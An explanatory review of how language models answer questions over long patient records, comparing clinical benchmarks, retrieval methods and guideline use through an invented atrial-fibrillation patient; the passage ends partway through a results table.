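# Long-context question answering over clinical records: retrieval versus inference in language models

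## What does a question about a long patient record ask of a language model?

In long-context question answering over clinical records, a language model receives one patient's medical record, which can run to hundreds of documents, and must answer a question about that patient. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians at a growing number of institutions can ask such questions through a chat interface inside the record system instead of searching the notes by hand. To find out how far to trust the answers, researchers build benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers.

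A model can answer a benchmark question correctly by working out the answer from facts in different notes, by finding one sentence that contains it, or by guessing. A doctor who wants to rely on the model for the next patient needs to know which it did, and much of the research in this field tries to find out. Retrieval is finding the evidence, meaning the statements in the record that support the right answer. Inference is deriving an answer that no single passage states, by combining, dating or comparing pieces of evidence or by applying medical knowledge to them.

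### What a record contains, and how long it is

A record, or electronic health record, contains all the documents and data held on one patient, in time order. Some of it is tabular, including laboratory values, vital signs and prescriptions. The rest is notes that staff write, such as progress notes during a hospital stay, a discharge summary at the end of it and radiology reports on scans. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) is a benchmark with 976 real pregnancy histories from one hospital. Each history covers a single pregnancy, yet by the time a clinician has a decision to make, the average one holds 479 laboratory tests, 82 vital-sign measurements, 25 notes, six ultrasound reports and three medication records. Cahoon and colleagues sampled 68 Stanford patients with at least 100 notes each; the median patient had 400, and one had 9,319.

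Outsiders rarely get to see patient records, so many benchmarks draw on MIMIC, a family of de-identified databases from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that covers adults who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2019. Each patient's dates are shifted by a constant amount, which preserves the intervals between them. The version's text collection, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), holds 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports, but no progress notes. Researchers must complete training and sign a data use agreement to access it.

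Models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, including its answer (Claude Platform Docs, *Context windows*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

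Whether a record fits in a model's context window depends heavily on the patient. The pregnancy histories average 30,800 tokens. *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a benchmark that presents a patient's successive hospital admissions as one long conversation, has 100 timelines averaging about 74,500 tokens. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) added the rest of each patient's MIMIC notes to four older question sets, and the averages still came to only 4,000 to 46,000 tokens. All of these fit easily into the largest windows of 2026. In the Stanford sample, though, the evidence for one question began 7.2 million tokens before the question arose. "Long" in this literature therefore covers more than a thousandfold range, and a result from one end may not hold at the other.

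### Four questions about one invented patient

Take an invented patient, born in January 1943, with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart and so raises the risk of stroke. Warfarin and apixaban are both anticoagulants: they hinder clotting, and their main danger is bleeding. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, so a rising level points to declining kidney function. Among several hundred other documents, the record contains these:

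| Date | Document | Content |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Clinic note | New nonvalvular atrial fibrillation; doctor starts warfarin; weight 71 kg; creatinine 1.0 mg/dL |
| August 2021 | Discharge summary | Gastrointestinal bleed on warfarin; doctors stop warfarin; creatinine 1.2 mg/dL |
| May 2023 | Cardiology note | Doctor starts apixaban, 5 mg twice daily; weight 68 kg; creatinine 1.3 mg/dL |
| February 2024 | Orthopaedic note | Knee pain; patient takes naproxen most days; medication list includes warfarin |
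| November 2025 | Clinic note | Apixaban 5 mg twice daily continues; weight 66 kg |
| November 2025 | Laboratory result | Creatinine 1.6 mg/dL |

In the simplest set-up, the model gets all this as one long text containing an instruction, the notes with their dates and types, the laboratory values as further lines, and the question. The question also needs a date. Cahoon and colleagues define the task as answering a clinical question about a specific patient at a specific point in time, from what the record held up to then. In their benchmark, that point is a hospital admission. For the invented patient, the answer to "Is the patient taking an anticoagulant?" is yes in 2020, no in 2022 and yes again in 2024. The date used here is December 2025.

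"Why did the doctors stop warfarin?" is a lookup question. The August 2021 discharge summary gives the reason close to the word "warfarin", so a model needs to do little more than find that passage.

The question *What is the patient's most recent creatinine?* matches four passages in the table equally well, and in a real record it might match a hundred. Each passage contains a true value, so the model can find a real creatinine result and still answer incorrectly. The evidence is one line in one document, but nothing in that line marks it as the latest, so the model has to compare the passages' dates to choose 1.6.

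*How long did the patient go without an anticoagulant after the bleed?* One note gives the date warfarin ended and another gives the date apixaban began. The difference is 21 months, a figure that appears nowhere in the record. The model must know that both drugs are anticoagulants. Strictly, it must also check everything written between the two dates to establish that the patient took no other anticoagulant, because no passage says so. And it must not be misled by the warfarin on the 2024 orthopaedic list, which is there only because someone pasted in an old medication list.

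*Is the current apixaban dose still the recommended one?* Answering this requires a rule from outside the record. Under the US FDA label, the recommended dose in nonvalvular atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice daily, or 2.5 mg twice daily for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. In May 2023 the patient was 80 but met neither of the other criteria, so the recommended dose was 5 mg. By November 2025 the patient's creatinine had passed 1.5 mg/dL, so the recommended dose is now 2.5 mg.

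A model can get the dose question right or wrong for different reasons. If it retrieves the 2023 creatinine value, it can apply the dosing rule correctly and still reach the wrong dose. If it has all the right values but not the rule, it cannot work out the dose. A model that only associates old age and poor kidney function with smaller doses will answer correctly without retrieving the values or applying the rule. The answer "no, it should be lower" is the same however the model reached it, so some experiments give the model only the relevant statements and check how its answers change.

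Benchmarks sort their questions in ways that only partly follow these differences. Cahoon and colleagues separate "single-hop" questions, about one event, from "multi-hop" questions, which require combining facts or points in time. *MedLoCoMo* separates questions that require reasoning within one admission from those that require reasoning across several, and adds a group that the record cannot answer. If asked when the invented patient started dialysis, for example, a model should reply that the record has no such event. Both schemes sort questions largely by where the evidence is, whereas the LongMedBench benchmark sorts them by the kind of work they require. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) summarizes LongMedBench as covering factual retrieval, temporal reasoning and clinical decisions.

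The two ways of sorting questions can give different results. By location, a question about the latest creatinine is a single-note question, though answering it means comparing values across years. The dose question would also become a single-note question if one discharge summary listed age, weight, creatinine, diagnosis and dose, but the inference would be just as hard. A gap between single-note and multi-note scores is therefore weak evidence about inference unless one also knows what the questions required.

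### Where the line between retrieval and inference blurs

For many clinical questions, finding the evidence already requires some reasoning. Suppose a doctor asks whether anything in the record makes apixaban riskier for this patient. The patient's 2021 bleed is obviously relevant. A line in an orthopaedic note about naproxen for a sore knee also belongs in the answer, but it mentions neither apixaban nor bleeding. Only a reader who knows that naproxen can injure the stomach lining and itself hampers clotting will recognise that it is relevant.

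A model that leaves out the naproxen can be described as failing to find the line or as failing to understand it. Cahoon and colleagues make the point more generally, saying that their multi-hop questions require reasoning about what is relevant in the clinical context. Choosing the evidence therefore takes medical knowledge, even before the model combines or compares anything. For a question like the one about the latest creatinine, anyone can list the relevant passages by searching for a word, so the distinction between retrieval and inference is clear. As questions become more open, more of the inference goes into finding the evidence.

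### Three forms of answer

In some benchmarks, the model must mark a span, a stretch of text copied word for word from the record. Two of the sets that AlMannaa and colleagues use have this form: CliniQG4QA, with 1,287 question-answer pairs on clinical notes, and RadQA, with physicians' questions on radiology reports. A model's span is easy to check against the one that experts marked. But the format only allows answers that appear in the record, such as "gastrointestinal bleed", and excludes those that the record doesn't state, such as "21 months". Span questions therefore mostly test retrieval, though choosing the right span sometimes takes some reasoning.

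Multiple choice removes that limit because the options can include conclusions that no note contains, and scoring only requires counting correct answers. But the options can also hint at how to reach the answer. A model given "21 months" as one of four choices no longer has to work out that it needs to subtract two dates. Random guessing would also be right one time in four.

Free text comes closest to what a clinician would want from a chat interface. A good answer to the question about bleeding risk would mention the earlier bleed, the naproxen, the patient's age and the falling kidney function, in any order or wording. Reference answers in the benchmark by Cahoon and colleagues rest on a median of five facts and as many as 21. Free-text answers can be partly right, which makes grading them a research problem. EHRNoteQA is useful here because its 962 questions come with both multiple-choice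 options and free-text reference answers. The patients in it have an average of about 2.3 discharge summaries each.

### Three ways of supplying the record

The most direct method is to give the model the whole record, or as much as fits. Anthropic's interface rejects an input that exceeds the context window, so someone has to decide what to drop from the longest records. Cahoon and colleagues added notes, starting with the newest, until the window was full. In a second version, they stopped at 180,000 tokens for every model. For 63 of their 508 questions, the earliest fact needed lay further back than that limit, so the model never received part of the evidence, and wrong answers to those questions can't be used to judge how well it reads.

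In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program picks excerpts from the record and the model answers from those. The program cuts the notes into chunks and scores each chunk against the question. One common method, BM25, gives higher scores to chunks that share words with the question, with more weight on rare words. Another, dense retrieval, turns the question and each chunk into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. A chunk's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the question's. If someone asks about "blood thinners" and a note mentions only apixaban, BM25 will miss the note because it shares no words with the question, but dense retrieval has a fair chance of finding it.

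AlMannaa and colleagues combine the two rankings. They score each chunk by adding 1/(k + rank) from each ranking, where k is a constant that reduces the advantage of the top ranks, and keep the chunks with the highest totals. Another model then reorders these by how well each word of the question matches the chunk, and the top chunks go to the language model in date order. One variant replaces each chunk with the whole note, which restores the surrounding text. Cahoon and colleagues ran BM25 and dense retrieval separately and passed on the 50 best chunks, about 50,000 tokens, in order of score, with the date attached to each. Neither kind of score takes the date into account, so retrieval can miss the newest creatinine result. A model asked for the latest creatinine could then compare all the dates it has and still be wrong.

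A search agent is a language model that queries the record repeatedly and decides when it has enough information to answer. Cahoon and colleagues built one that starts with a count of the patient's notes by type and their date range, then drafts a plan. It can then search by keyword, note type and date, open a full note, or get a summary of a batch of notes, and it revises its draft answer after each step. The agent could take up to 300 turns, but Claude Opus 4.7 used about four on average and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 about six.

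Here the model chooses what to retrieve. On the question about the gap in treatment, an agent might search for "warfarin", open the discharge summary, search for "apixaban", open the cardiology note and subtract one date from the other. To rule out another anticoagulant in between, it would have to generate the names of other drugs, such as rivaroxaban or heparin, and search for those too. An agent that skips this step also answers 21 months, which happens to be correct for this patient.

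## How do patient histories, radiology reports and guidelines differ from other long documents?

A patient history has many authors, and hardly anyone goes back to edit it. By contrast, a novel has one author and one final text. An encyclopedia page has many authors, but its editors overwrite whatever has gone out of date, so readers see only the latest version. A radiology report is short, but a reader often needs earlier reports to understand it. A guideline consists of rules, and to apply them, a reader has to work out which of its conditions a given patient meets.

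### Patient histories

The 68 Stanford patients in the benchmark by Cahoon and colleagues had 63,878 notes in total. The average of about 940 per patient is more than twice the median of 400, so a few very large records hold much of the text. For the median question, the earliest fact needed was 38,000 tokens (about 28,000 words) before the admission. That is shorter than most novels, so length alone doesn't make the typical question unusual.

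A bigger difference is that patient histories contain so much repetition. Clinicians paste text from earlier notes into new ones, and billing practices lead them to record the same diagnosis at visit after visit. *Context Clues* (Wornow, Bedi and colleagues, 2025) measured repetition in the coded part of the record, treating each history as a sequence of events such as diagnoses, laboratory results and prescriptions. It excluded notes, so its figures don't directly measure pasted text. The 2.5 million patients in its training data, all from one academic medical centre, had on average 1,364 events each but only 237 different ones.

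Their measure is the n-gram repetition rate, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive events:

repetition rate = (distinct n-grams that occur more than once) ÷ (all distinct n-grams)

Wornow and colleagues found that the histories of half a million patients were much more repetitive than a collection of Wikipedia articles, especially for runs of three and four events. They measured the share of distinct events or words, and of distinct runs of them, that recur. In the sequence "atrial fibrillation, creatinine test, atrial fibrillation, knee pain", one of the three distinct events recurs, so the rate for single events is one third. None of the three pairs recurs, so the rate for pairs is zero. Single words recur in any text, but long runs seldom recur unless someone has copied them or a routine has produced them again.

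The measure can't separate those two causes. As Wornow and colleagues point out, a repeated laboratory test in intensive care probably carries more information than a repeated code for chronic high blood pressure. Copying can even help a reader. If every later note for the invented patient listed the 2021 bleed, a model would easily find it in the newest pages. To allow for this, Cahoon and colleagues counted only the most recent mention of each fact when they measured how far back the evidence lay. The 38,000 tokens are therefore the distance to the latest copy, and the original statement may be much older.

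Copying does harm when the copied statement is no longer true. Suppose a doctor had asked in March 2024 which anticoagulant the invented patient takes. A model that relied on the newest document, the orthopaedic note, would have picked the wrong drug because that note still listed warfarin. A model that chose the most frequently mentioned drug would have made the same mistake if several departments had pasted in the same old list. To resolve the conflict with the 2023 cardiology note, a reader has to recognise that the cardiologist was deciding which drug to use, while the orthopaedic surgeon was only copying a list. The date at the top of a note isn't enough to resolve it, because notes can mix findings from current and past encounters, as Cahoon and colleagues observe.

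*MedOdyssey* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a set of ten medical datasets with inputs from 4,000 to 200,000 tokens, includes a simplified version of this problem. In one task, models had to list in order the counts from a story about counting penguins, which were scattered through a long text. GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, solved 11 of 14 items in which the counts simply rose, but none of the 14 in which the story included corrections. Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-4o came out in May 2024, but its results still illustrate the difference between finding scattered statements and recognizing which ones replace others.

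Negation causes a related difficulty, because a keyword search for "stroke" will return "no history of stroke". A patient's record may also contain "stroke ruled out", "mother had a stroke" or "at risk of stroke", none of which means that the patient had one. Novels contain negations too, but in patient histories negations are routine because clinicians record what they looked for and did not find.

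Clinical records are also unevenly spaced in time. A week in hospital can produce dozens of notes and the following two years none, so the distance between two passages is a poor measure of the time between the events. Wornow and colleagues measured this irregularity as the standard deviation of the gaps between consecutive events, which was between 115 days and 3.2 years for most patients.

They then tested whether repetition and irregularity go with worse predictions. Their models were small, with about 120 million parameters, and could not answer questions. They estimated the probability of 14 outcomes, such as a return to hospital within 30 days or a new diagnosis of lupus. The error measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. These are the results for Mamba,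 their best model, with a short and a long context window:

| Patients ranked by | Context window | Error, lowest quarter | Error, highest quarter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 1,000 tokens | 0.0644 | 0.0790 | 23% |
| Repetition | 16,000 tokens | 0.0605 | 0.0746 | 23% |
| Irregularity | 1,000 tokens | 0.0693 | 0.0764 | 10% |
| Irregularity | 16,000 tokens | 0.0641 | 0.0723 | 13% |

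Wornow and colleagues conclude that models with longer windows are more robust to both properties. The longer window reduced the error in both the lowest and highest quarters, but it did not narrow the gap between them. The gap also does not prove that repetition makes a model less accurate. The Brier score tends to be higher in a group where the outcome is common than in one where it is very rare, even if the model has equally good information about both. Patients with highly repetitive records are probably sicker, so more common outcomes could account for part of the gap.

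A language model usually predicts the next word better as it gets further into an article, because it has more context. Wornow and colleagues also found that in patient histories the median prediction got worse towards the end, even when the model had all the earlier events. They suspect that illness becomes more varied as people age, which makes earlier events less useful for predicting later ones.

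Tabular data poses another difficulty because it takes many more tokens when written as text. The models in *Context Clues* used a special vocabulary with one token per event. A general language model has to read each event as words, such as "ICD-10 I21: Acute myocardial infarction", which begins with a code from the International Classification of Diseases. Kaul, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *The Verbose Context Problem in Medical Records* that a typical code takes 8 to 20 tokens. The 16,000-token window in the table would therefore correspond to roughly 130,000 to 330,000 tokens of text. The longest history in the *Context Clues* training data, with 890,048 events, would take at least seven million tokens, excluding notes.

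Kaul and colleagues built a benchmark, PopMedQA, to study this problem. They generated more than 25,000 synthetic patients with 14 million coded events, or about 560 events each, and wrote questions about groups of 10 to 50 patients at a time. In one kind of question, the model must find the subset of emergency patients who share an unusual combination of symptoms. Most inputs are about 64,000, 128,000 or 256,000 tokens long. Many long-context tests bury a few relevant lines in irrelevant text, but PopMedQA's inputs are long mainly because the data the question is about is written out inefficiently.

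Turning the text into images to save tokens made answers significantly worse, and the models followed instructions less reliably. Systems that split a question into several smaller queries either did worse than a single pass or cost too much for the improvement they gave. These results don't carry over directly to questions about one person, because the questions compare whole groups of patients. The token count per event does carry over, so whether a record fits in the context window can depend on its format.

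### Radiology reports

Radiology reports are short. The 1,009 reports in the RadQA dataset average 274 tokens, and even when AlMannaa and colleagues gave models all the notes of the RadQA patients, the inputs averaged only 6,000 tokens and never exceeded 14,000. The reports are difficult because radiologists leave out a lot, expecting the reader to be another doctor who can look up the earlier scans.

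A radiology report may describe a finding only by comparison with an earlier scan. *RadQA* (Soni, Gudala and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which a radiologist compares a new chest X-ray with an earlier one for a 64-year-old man who recently had a heart attack and has increasing swelling and shortness of breath. The report describes his heart as "enlarged in size but stable in the interval" and the outline of the mediastinum, the central part of the chest, as "unchanged". To learn how large the heart is or what the outline looked like, a reader needs the earlier report, which may itself contain the word "unchanged". Readers can also easily mistake "stable" for good news, though here it means the heart is as enlarged as it was before.

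Patients tend to have a series of radiology reports. Patients in RadQA have ten on average, close to the average in MIMIC-III, the larger database that the reports come from. To answer a question such as "When did the heart first become enlarged?", a reader would have to go back through the series until they found a report in which the radiologist described the heart as normal.

Radiologists also hedge to show how certain they are. In the example, the findings are "consistent with acute CHF" (congestive heart failure), which means that the image fits the diagnosis without proving it. Another report in the dataset describes an opacity, or pale patch, as "consistent with atelectasis/pneumonia", so the patch could be collapsed lung tissue or an infection. A model that replies "the patient has pneumonia" has found the right sentence but misreported it, because the radiologist gave pneumonia only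 as a possibility.

Most radiology reports have two main parts. The findings describe the image in detail, and the impression summarises what matters for the doctor who ordered the scan. In the example, the impression mentions fluid in the lungs from heart failure and fluid around the lungs, but the enlarged heart appears only in the findings. A retrieval program that returns only the impression would miss the enlarged heart.

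Soni and colleagues built RadQA around this structure. They randomly selected 100 patients from those with 1 to 36 reports and included all of their reports. Two annotators with medical training then wrote questions while seeing only the referral, a short text explaining why the ordering doctor wants the scan. Hiding the report matters because people who can see the answer while writing questions tend to borrow its wording. It also keeps the questions close to what a doctor wants to know before the result arrives. If the referral mentioned suspected heart failure, an annotator might ask about it indirectly with a question such as "Did the cardiac silhouette enlarge?"

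The annotators then saw the whole report and independently marked the shortest passage that answered each question, once in the findings and once in the impression, before reconciling their answers. The dataset has 3,074 questions, each paired with both sections, which makes 6,148 question-section pairs. In 1,754 of these pairs, the section does not answer the question. For example, in the data files, which Soni and Roberts (2022) released under the same title, the question about the cardiac silhouette has an answer in the findings but none in the impression.

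The unanswerable pairs test whether a model can recognise that a text lacks the answer instead of returning the nearest match. This differs from recognising a negative answer. If a doctor asks about a pneumothorax (a lung collapsed by escaped air) and the report reads "No pneumothorax", the answer is no. In a sample of 100 answerable questions, 23 had negated answers like this one. If the report never mentions pneumothorax, whoever wrote it may not have looked for one, so the right response is that the report doesn't settle the question.

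Deciding whether a radiology report answers a question takes medical knowledge, and annotators often disagreed. Soni and colleagues examined 100 questions on which two annotators had differed, and in 27 of them one had marked an answer where the other saw none. One question asked whether the X-ray showed consolidated lungs, meaning lungs in which fluid or other material has replaced the air. One annotator marked "new apparent patchy opacities at both lung bases" and the other marked nothing. They settled on the patchy opacities, although the report doesn't use the word "consolidation". In a separate sample of 100 answerable questions, 73 needed medical or other outside knowledge to link the question to the answer.

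A model can also earn points by abstaining. One model that Soni and colleagues trained only on questions from an older, template-based dataset marked practically everything as unanswerable and still scored 35 out of 100 on the test set. Their best model scored 63.6 on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, while the human annotators averaged 84.5. All these models were versions of BERT, far smaller than the chat models of 2026, so the gap is weak evidence about current systems. AlMannaa and colleagues tested newer models on RadQA but removed the unanswerable questions, so their results don't show whether those models abstain when they should.

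RadQA largely doesn't test reading across a series of reports, since each question belongs to one report. About 18% of the sampled questions ask about change, but the radiologist has usually made the comparison already, as in a neck mass that "appears to have significantly increased in size". The shortest-passage rule can also cut the comparison from the answer. For "Did the cardiac silhouette enlarge?", the reference answer is "enlarged in size", without "but stable in the interval". That answer is enough for a doctor asking whether the heart is too big, but a doctor asking whether it has grown since the last scan needs the omitted words.

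### Guidelines

Expert panels write clinical practice guidelines to turn research evidence into recommendations. A reader who misses half a sentence in a novel can usually still follow the story, but in a guideline that half-sentence may be the exception that rules out the recommended drug as dangerous for the patient in question.

A single guideline recommendation can contain several kinds of information. *MedGuideX* (2026), a method for training models on guidelines, uses a language model to identify the target population, the clinical condition, the recommended action, any exceptions and the strength of the evidence. It then turns the recommendation into a decision tree and checks whether each condition is clear and every branch leads to an output. *Decision Knowledge Graphs* (2023) comes with 8,300 question-answer pairs on guidelines. A typical question is which treatment the guideline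 recommends for a 65-year-old with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia who has had no other cancer treatment and does not have the Philadelphia chromosome, a genetic abnormality that affects the choice of drugs. A different age, subtype or treatment history can lead to a different branch of the guideline.

The right rule also depends on place and date, because panels in different countries issue their own guidelines and revise them. If a panel changes a threshold in 2024, the new edition applies to a patient seen in 2025, but a decision from 2022 has to be judged by the old one. A record that covers twenty years may therefore contain several treatments that were right when doctors chose them but would be wrong today.

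Looking up a recommendation avoids most of this, but applying it does not. The creatinine threshold on the apixaban label is the same for everyone, but the right dose also depends on the invented patient's own values.

Several datasets test the first skill. *cpgQA* (2023) was an early dataset for reading comprehension of guidelines. Its questions have answers in the guideline text, and experts validated them. The best models of the time reproduced the answer exactly in 78% of cases. *cpgQA-DE* offers 200 validated questions on German guidelines. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) has 440 questions, including some that link several facts, compare treatments or involve a constraint. Those questions can require inference across passages, but their evidence comes from guidelines, not from a patient's record.

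In *MedOdyssey*, Fan and colleagues used three long American cancer guidelines only as filler. They inserted an unrelated fact, sometimes from a medical journal and sometimes from the plot of a video game, and asked about it. GPT-4o answered 81 of 100 questions correctly with 4,000 tokens of input and 80 of 100 with 128,000. A model can do this without understanding a single recommendation, so the scores show that it can retrieve a planted sentence from guideline text, but not whether it can use the guideline.

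*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of the second skill. It uses 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025, each paired with a generated conversation in which the recommendation applies. In one task, a model sees a conversation that follows the recommendation and has to identify the recommendation. In the other, the model has to continue the conversation, and a second model judges whether the reply follows the recommendation. The tested models did not receive the guideline, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

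The eight models, released between April 2024 and August 2025, identified 71% to 90% of the recommendations but followed only 22% to 63%. GPT-5 followed the most, although it identified fewer than DeepSeek-R1 did (79% against 90%), so a model that identifies more recommendations doesn't necessarily follow more. The gap between the two scores probably overstates the difference between knowing a recommendation and using it, because recognising advice that is already on the page is easier than producing it unprompted. GPT-5 gave the correct guideline title for only 30% of the recommendations, and no other model exceeded 14%. Without the title, a doctor can't easily check whether the advice belongs to the right country or the current edition.

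Language models still make errors when they are given a guideline and don't have to remember it. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of applying a guideline to a patient. In the first, the model reads the case and information from the guideline, then makes the decision. In the second, called MedDEx, the model first extracts the relevant facts from the case, such as earlier treatment or the size of a tumour. An ordinary computer program then uses those facts to work out what else the guideline needs, such as the stage of a cancer, and follows the guideline's branches. Finally, the model writes up the result.

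On MEGA-CDP, a benchmark that requires both a conclusion and the path to it, the small model Qwen3-8B reached the right conclusion in 83% of cases on its own and 96% with the program. Llama-3.1-8B went from 74% to 92%. Systems in which several copies of the model discuss the case scored 77% and 79%, lower than a single Qwen3-8B. Every method had the same guideline knowledge, so failure to find the rule can't explain these differences. Part of the gain may come from making the model fill in a fixed list of patient facts, but Lu and colleagues report that the program was also more reliable when both approaches started from the same facts.

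In the LungCURE benchmark, finding the facts was harder than reasoning from them. It has 1,000 lung cancer cases in Chinese and English, and one task is to work out the exact stage from the size of the tumour, the lymph nodes involved and any spread to other organs. Qwen3-8B got 3% of the English cases right when prompted directly, and only 32% when a program computed the stage from the facts the model extracted. If the program's rules are correct, most of the remaining errors must come from reading the case. Qwen3-8B is much weaker than the best models of December 2026, so the percentages would probably look different today. The method will stay useful for longer than these results, because replacing one step with a program shows how much of the error that step was causing.

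The cases in LungCURE and the conversations used by Tan and colleagues are prepared for a particular decision. *ObGynLongBench* also takes its rules from guidelines, but applies them to real pregnancy histories, which contain repetition and outdated statements. The model first has to find the facts among hundreds of test results, then apply the guideline's conditional rules to them.

### What legal files and code repositories share

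Most of these difficulties also occur outside medicine. A lawyer reading a case file also deals with conflicting statements, text pasted from earlier filings and long periods in which nothing happened. Statutes, like guidelines, have conditions, thresholds, exceptions and successive versions. In a code repository, a function may depend on definitions in many other files, programmers copy blocks of code, and old comments describe behaviour that has since changed. Server logs and parts lists are also verbose because they turn short codes into long text.

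Wornow and colleagues compared patient histories only with Wikipedia, whose editors work to remove repetition, so the measurements don't show that medicine is worse than other fields in these respects. A collection of insurance contracts, full of standard clauses, might be much closer to the patient histories.

The remaining differences are mostly in how a reader can settle a doubt. A programmer can run a piece of code to see what it does, and the version history shows which line replaced which. Formal rules determine which version of a statute is in force. A patient record offers no comparable way to establish whether someone takes warfarin. The latest document may be wrong, as the orthopaedic note was in early 2024, and the pharmacy data may show only that the patient collected the tablets. A two-year gap in the notes may mean that the patient was well or that another hospital treated them.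 A legal case file can have the same problem, since a witness may be mistaken and documents may be missing, so in this respect patient records differ more from code than from legal documents.

The other difference is the knowledge needed to connect a question with its evidence. Law and programming also require expertise, but expertise in one field does not transfer to another. A model's skill at tracing a function through a large repository gives little reason to expect that it will connect a doctor's question about "infiltrates" with a report that mentions only "diffuse bilateral pulmonary opacities".

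## Can the questions be answered without reasoning over the record?

Benchmark questions are often easier than the one about "infiltrates". If a question repeats a word from the evidence in the record, a model can find the answer by matching that word. If the question is multiple choice, a model may be able to pick the right option without seeing the record.

### Questions made from templates

Writing questions about patient records takes medical training and a lot of time. In *emrQA* (2018), Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues avoided most of that work by reusing labels that experts had already attached to clinical notes for other research. They began with questions that clinicians ask, most of them from *Annotating Electronic Medical Records for Question Answering* (2018), for which eleven medical students wrote 5,696 questions about 71 patient records. Pampari and colleagues then replaced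 the specific terms with placeholders, so that "What is the dosage of insulin?" became "What is the dosage of X?" This gave them 680 templates.

A program then filled in the templates from the labels. For example, if an expert had marked nitroglycerin as a drug and 40 mg as its dosage, the program generated a question about nitroglycerin's dosage and used the labelled line of the note as the answer. The method produced 455,837 question-answer pairs from 2,425 notes.

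It also made word matching easy, because the term in the question usually comes from the line that answers it. Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, checked 50 question-answer pairs from each of two subsets that make up 80% of the dataset. The answer contained the question's key phrase in 96% of the pairs about medication and in all the pairs about relations between problems, tests and treatments. To answer "Has this patient ever been on Flagyl?", a model only needs to find the line with "Flagyl", the brand name of an antibiotic.

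The share of questions that need inference is harder to establish. Pampari and colleagues labelled 105 questions by hand and found that 39% required medical or world knowledge, 24% required information from several sentences, 18% required reasoning about time and 13% required arithmetic. A question could belong to more than one group. Some of these labels overstate the reasoning required. Their example of reasoning about time is a question about the result of a blood-sugar test on a particular date, and the line containing the answer includes both the test's name and the date.

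Yue and colleagues examined 100 questions that a reading model had got wrong, and judged that only 2% of the errors might be due to missing outside knowledge. This figure isn't comparable with the 39%, which is a share of questions, not of errors. Yue and colleagues mention two possible reasons for so few knowledge errors. The model may already have the knowledge, or a word shared by the question and its answer may let the model do without it. The shared phrases are better evidence than the 2% that the questions are easy, though a question can share a phrase with its answer and still require some knowledge.

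The dataset's size was also misleading. DocReader, a small model from 2017, did about as well when trained on 20% of the medication questions and 5% of the relation questions as when trained on the full sets. With the smaller sets, its word-overlap scores were about 70 out of 100 on medication questions and 95 on relation questions. Human experts who answered a sample of the questions scored 75 and 95 against the same reference answers. Their medication score is low because many of the medication answers start or stop mid-sentence. Faulty answers also account for some of the difficulty that Pampari and colleagues inferred from a similar model's low scores.

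Medical experts working with Yue and colleagues wrote 50 new questions about MIMIC-III notes to test what models had learned from emrQA. DocReader, which had scored 95 on the original relation questions, scored 72 on 12 new questions that followed the old templates, 57 on 21 paraphrases and 35 on 17 questions of a new kind. The first drop probably reflects the unfamiliar notes, since the question forms had not changed. The later drops suggest that the model depended on familiar wording, although the scores are only rough because the groups are so small. Today's chat models are far more capable and don't need training on emrQA, so the result is better evidence about the dataset than about them.

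### Answering with no record

Kweon, Kim and colleagues (2024) designed *EHRNoteQA* to have questions closer to what clinicians ask, including some that span several hospital stays. They had GPT-4 read each patient's discharge summaries and write a question, a full answer and four wrong options. Three clinicians then reviewed the results, dropping 38 of the 1,000 questions and rewriting about a quarter of the wrong options because they were too obviously wrong. Random guessing among the five options gets 20% right.

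Medical knowledge can help a model score well above 20%. One question asks how doctors treated a patient's cellulitis of the left breast. Cellulitis is a bacterial skin infection, so "antibiotics" is a good guess for any patient. About 64% of the questions involve treatment, and for many conditions the usual treatment is well known.

The simplest way to measure this is a no-record baseline, the score a model gets on the same questions without the record. AlMannaa and colleagues included one in an experiment that gave models either no notes, all of the patient's notes, only the relevant notes (those each dataset identifies as the source of the answer), or only the other notes. Besides EHRNoteQA, they used the span questions of RadQA and CliniQG4QA and 478 free-text questions from EHR-DS-QA, which language models wrote and a physician verified. Kweon and colleagues cite an analysis that found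 96% of CliniQG4QA's questions still follow emrQA's templates, so it has some of the same weaknesses as emrQA.

All four models belong to the Qwen family and came out between September 2024 and March 2025. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B have about 7 and 32 billion parameters. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B is a version of the smaller one with extra medical training, and QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. These are the results for the two Qwen2.5 models:

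| Questions | Model | No notes | Other notes only | All notes | Relevant notes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRNoteQA, multiple choice | 7B | 51.5 | 59.9 | 78.8 | 80.9 |
| EHRNoteQA, multiple choice | 32B | 58.3 | 58.7 | 91.0 | 90.3 |
| EHRNoteQA, free text | 7B | 9.7 | 25.2 | 70.5 | 74.4 |
| EHRNoteQA, free text | 32B | 0.7 | 25.6 | 67.9 | 76.0 |
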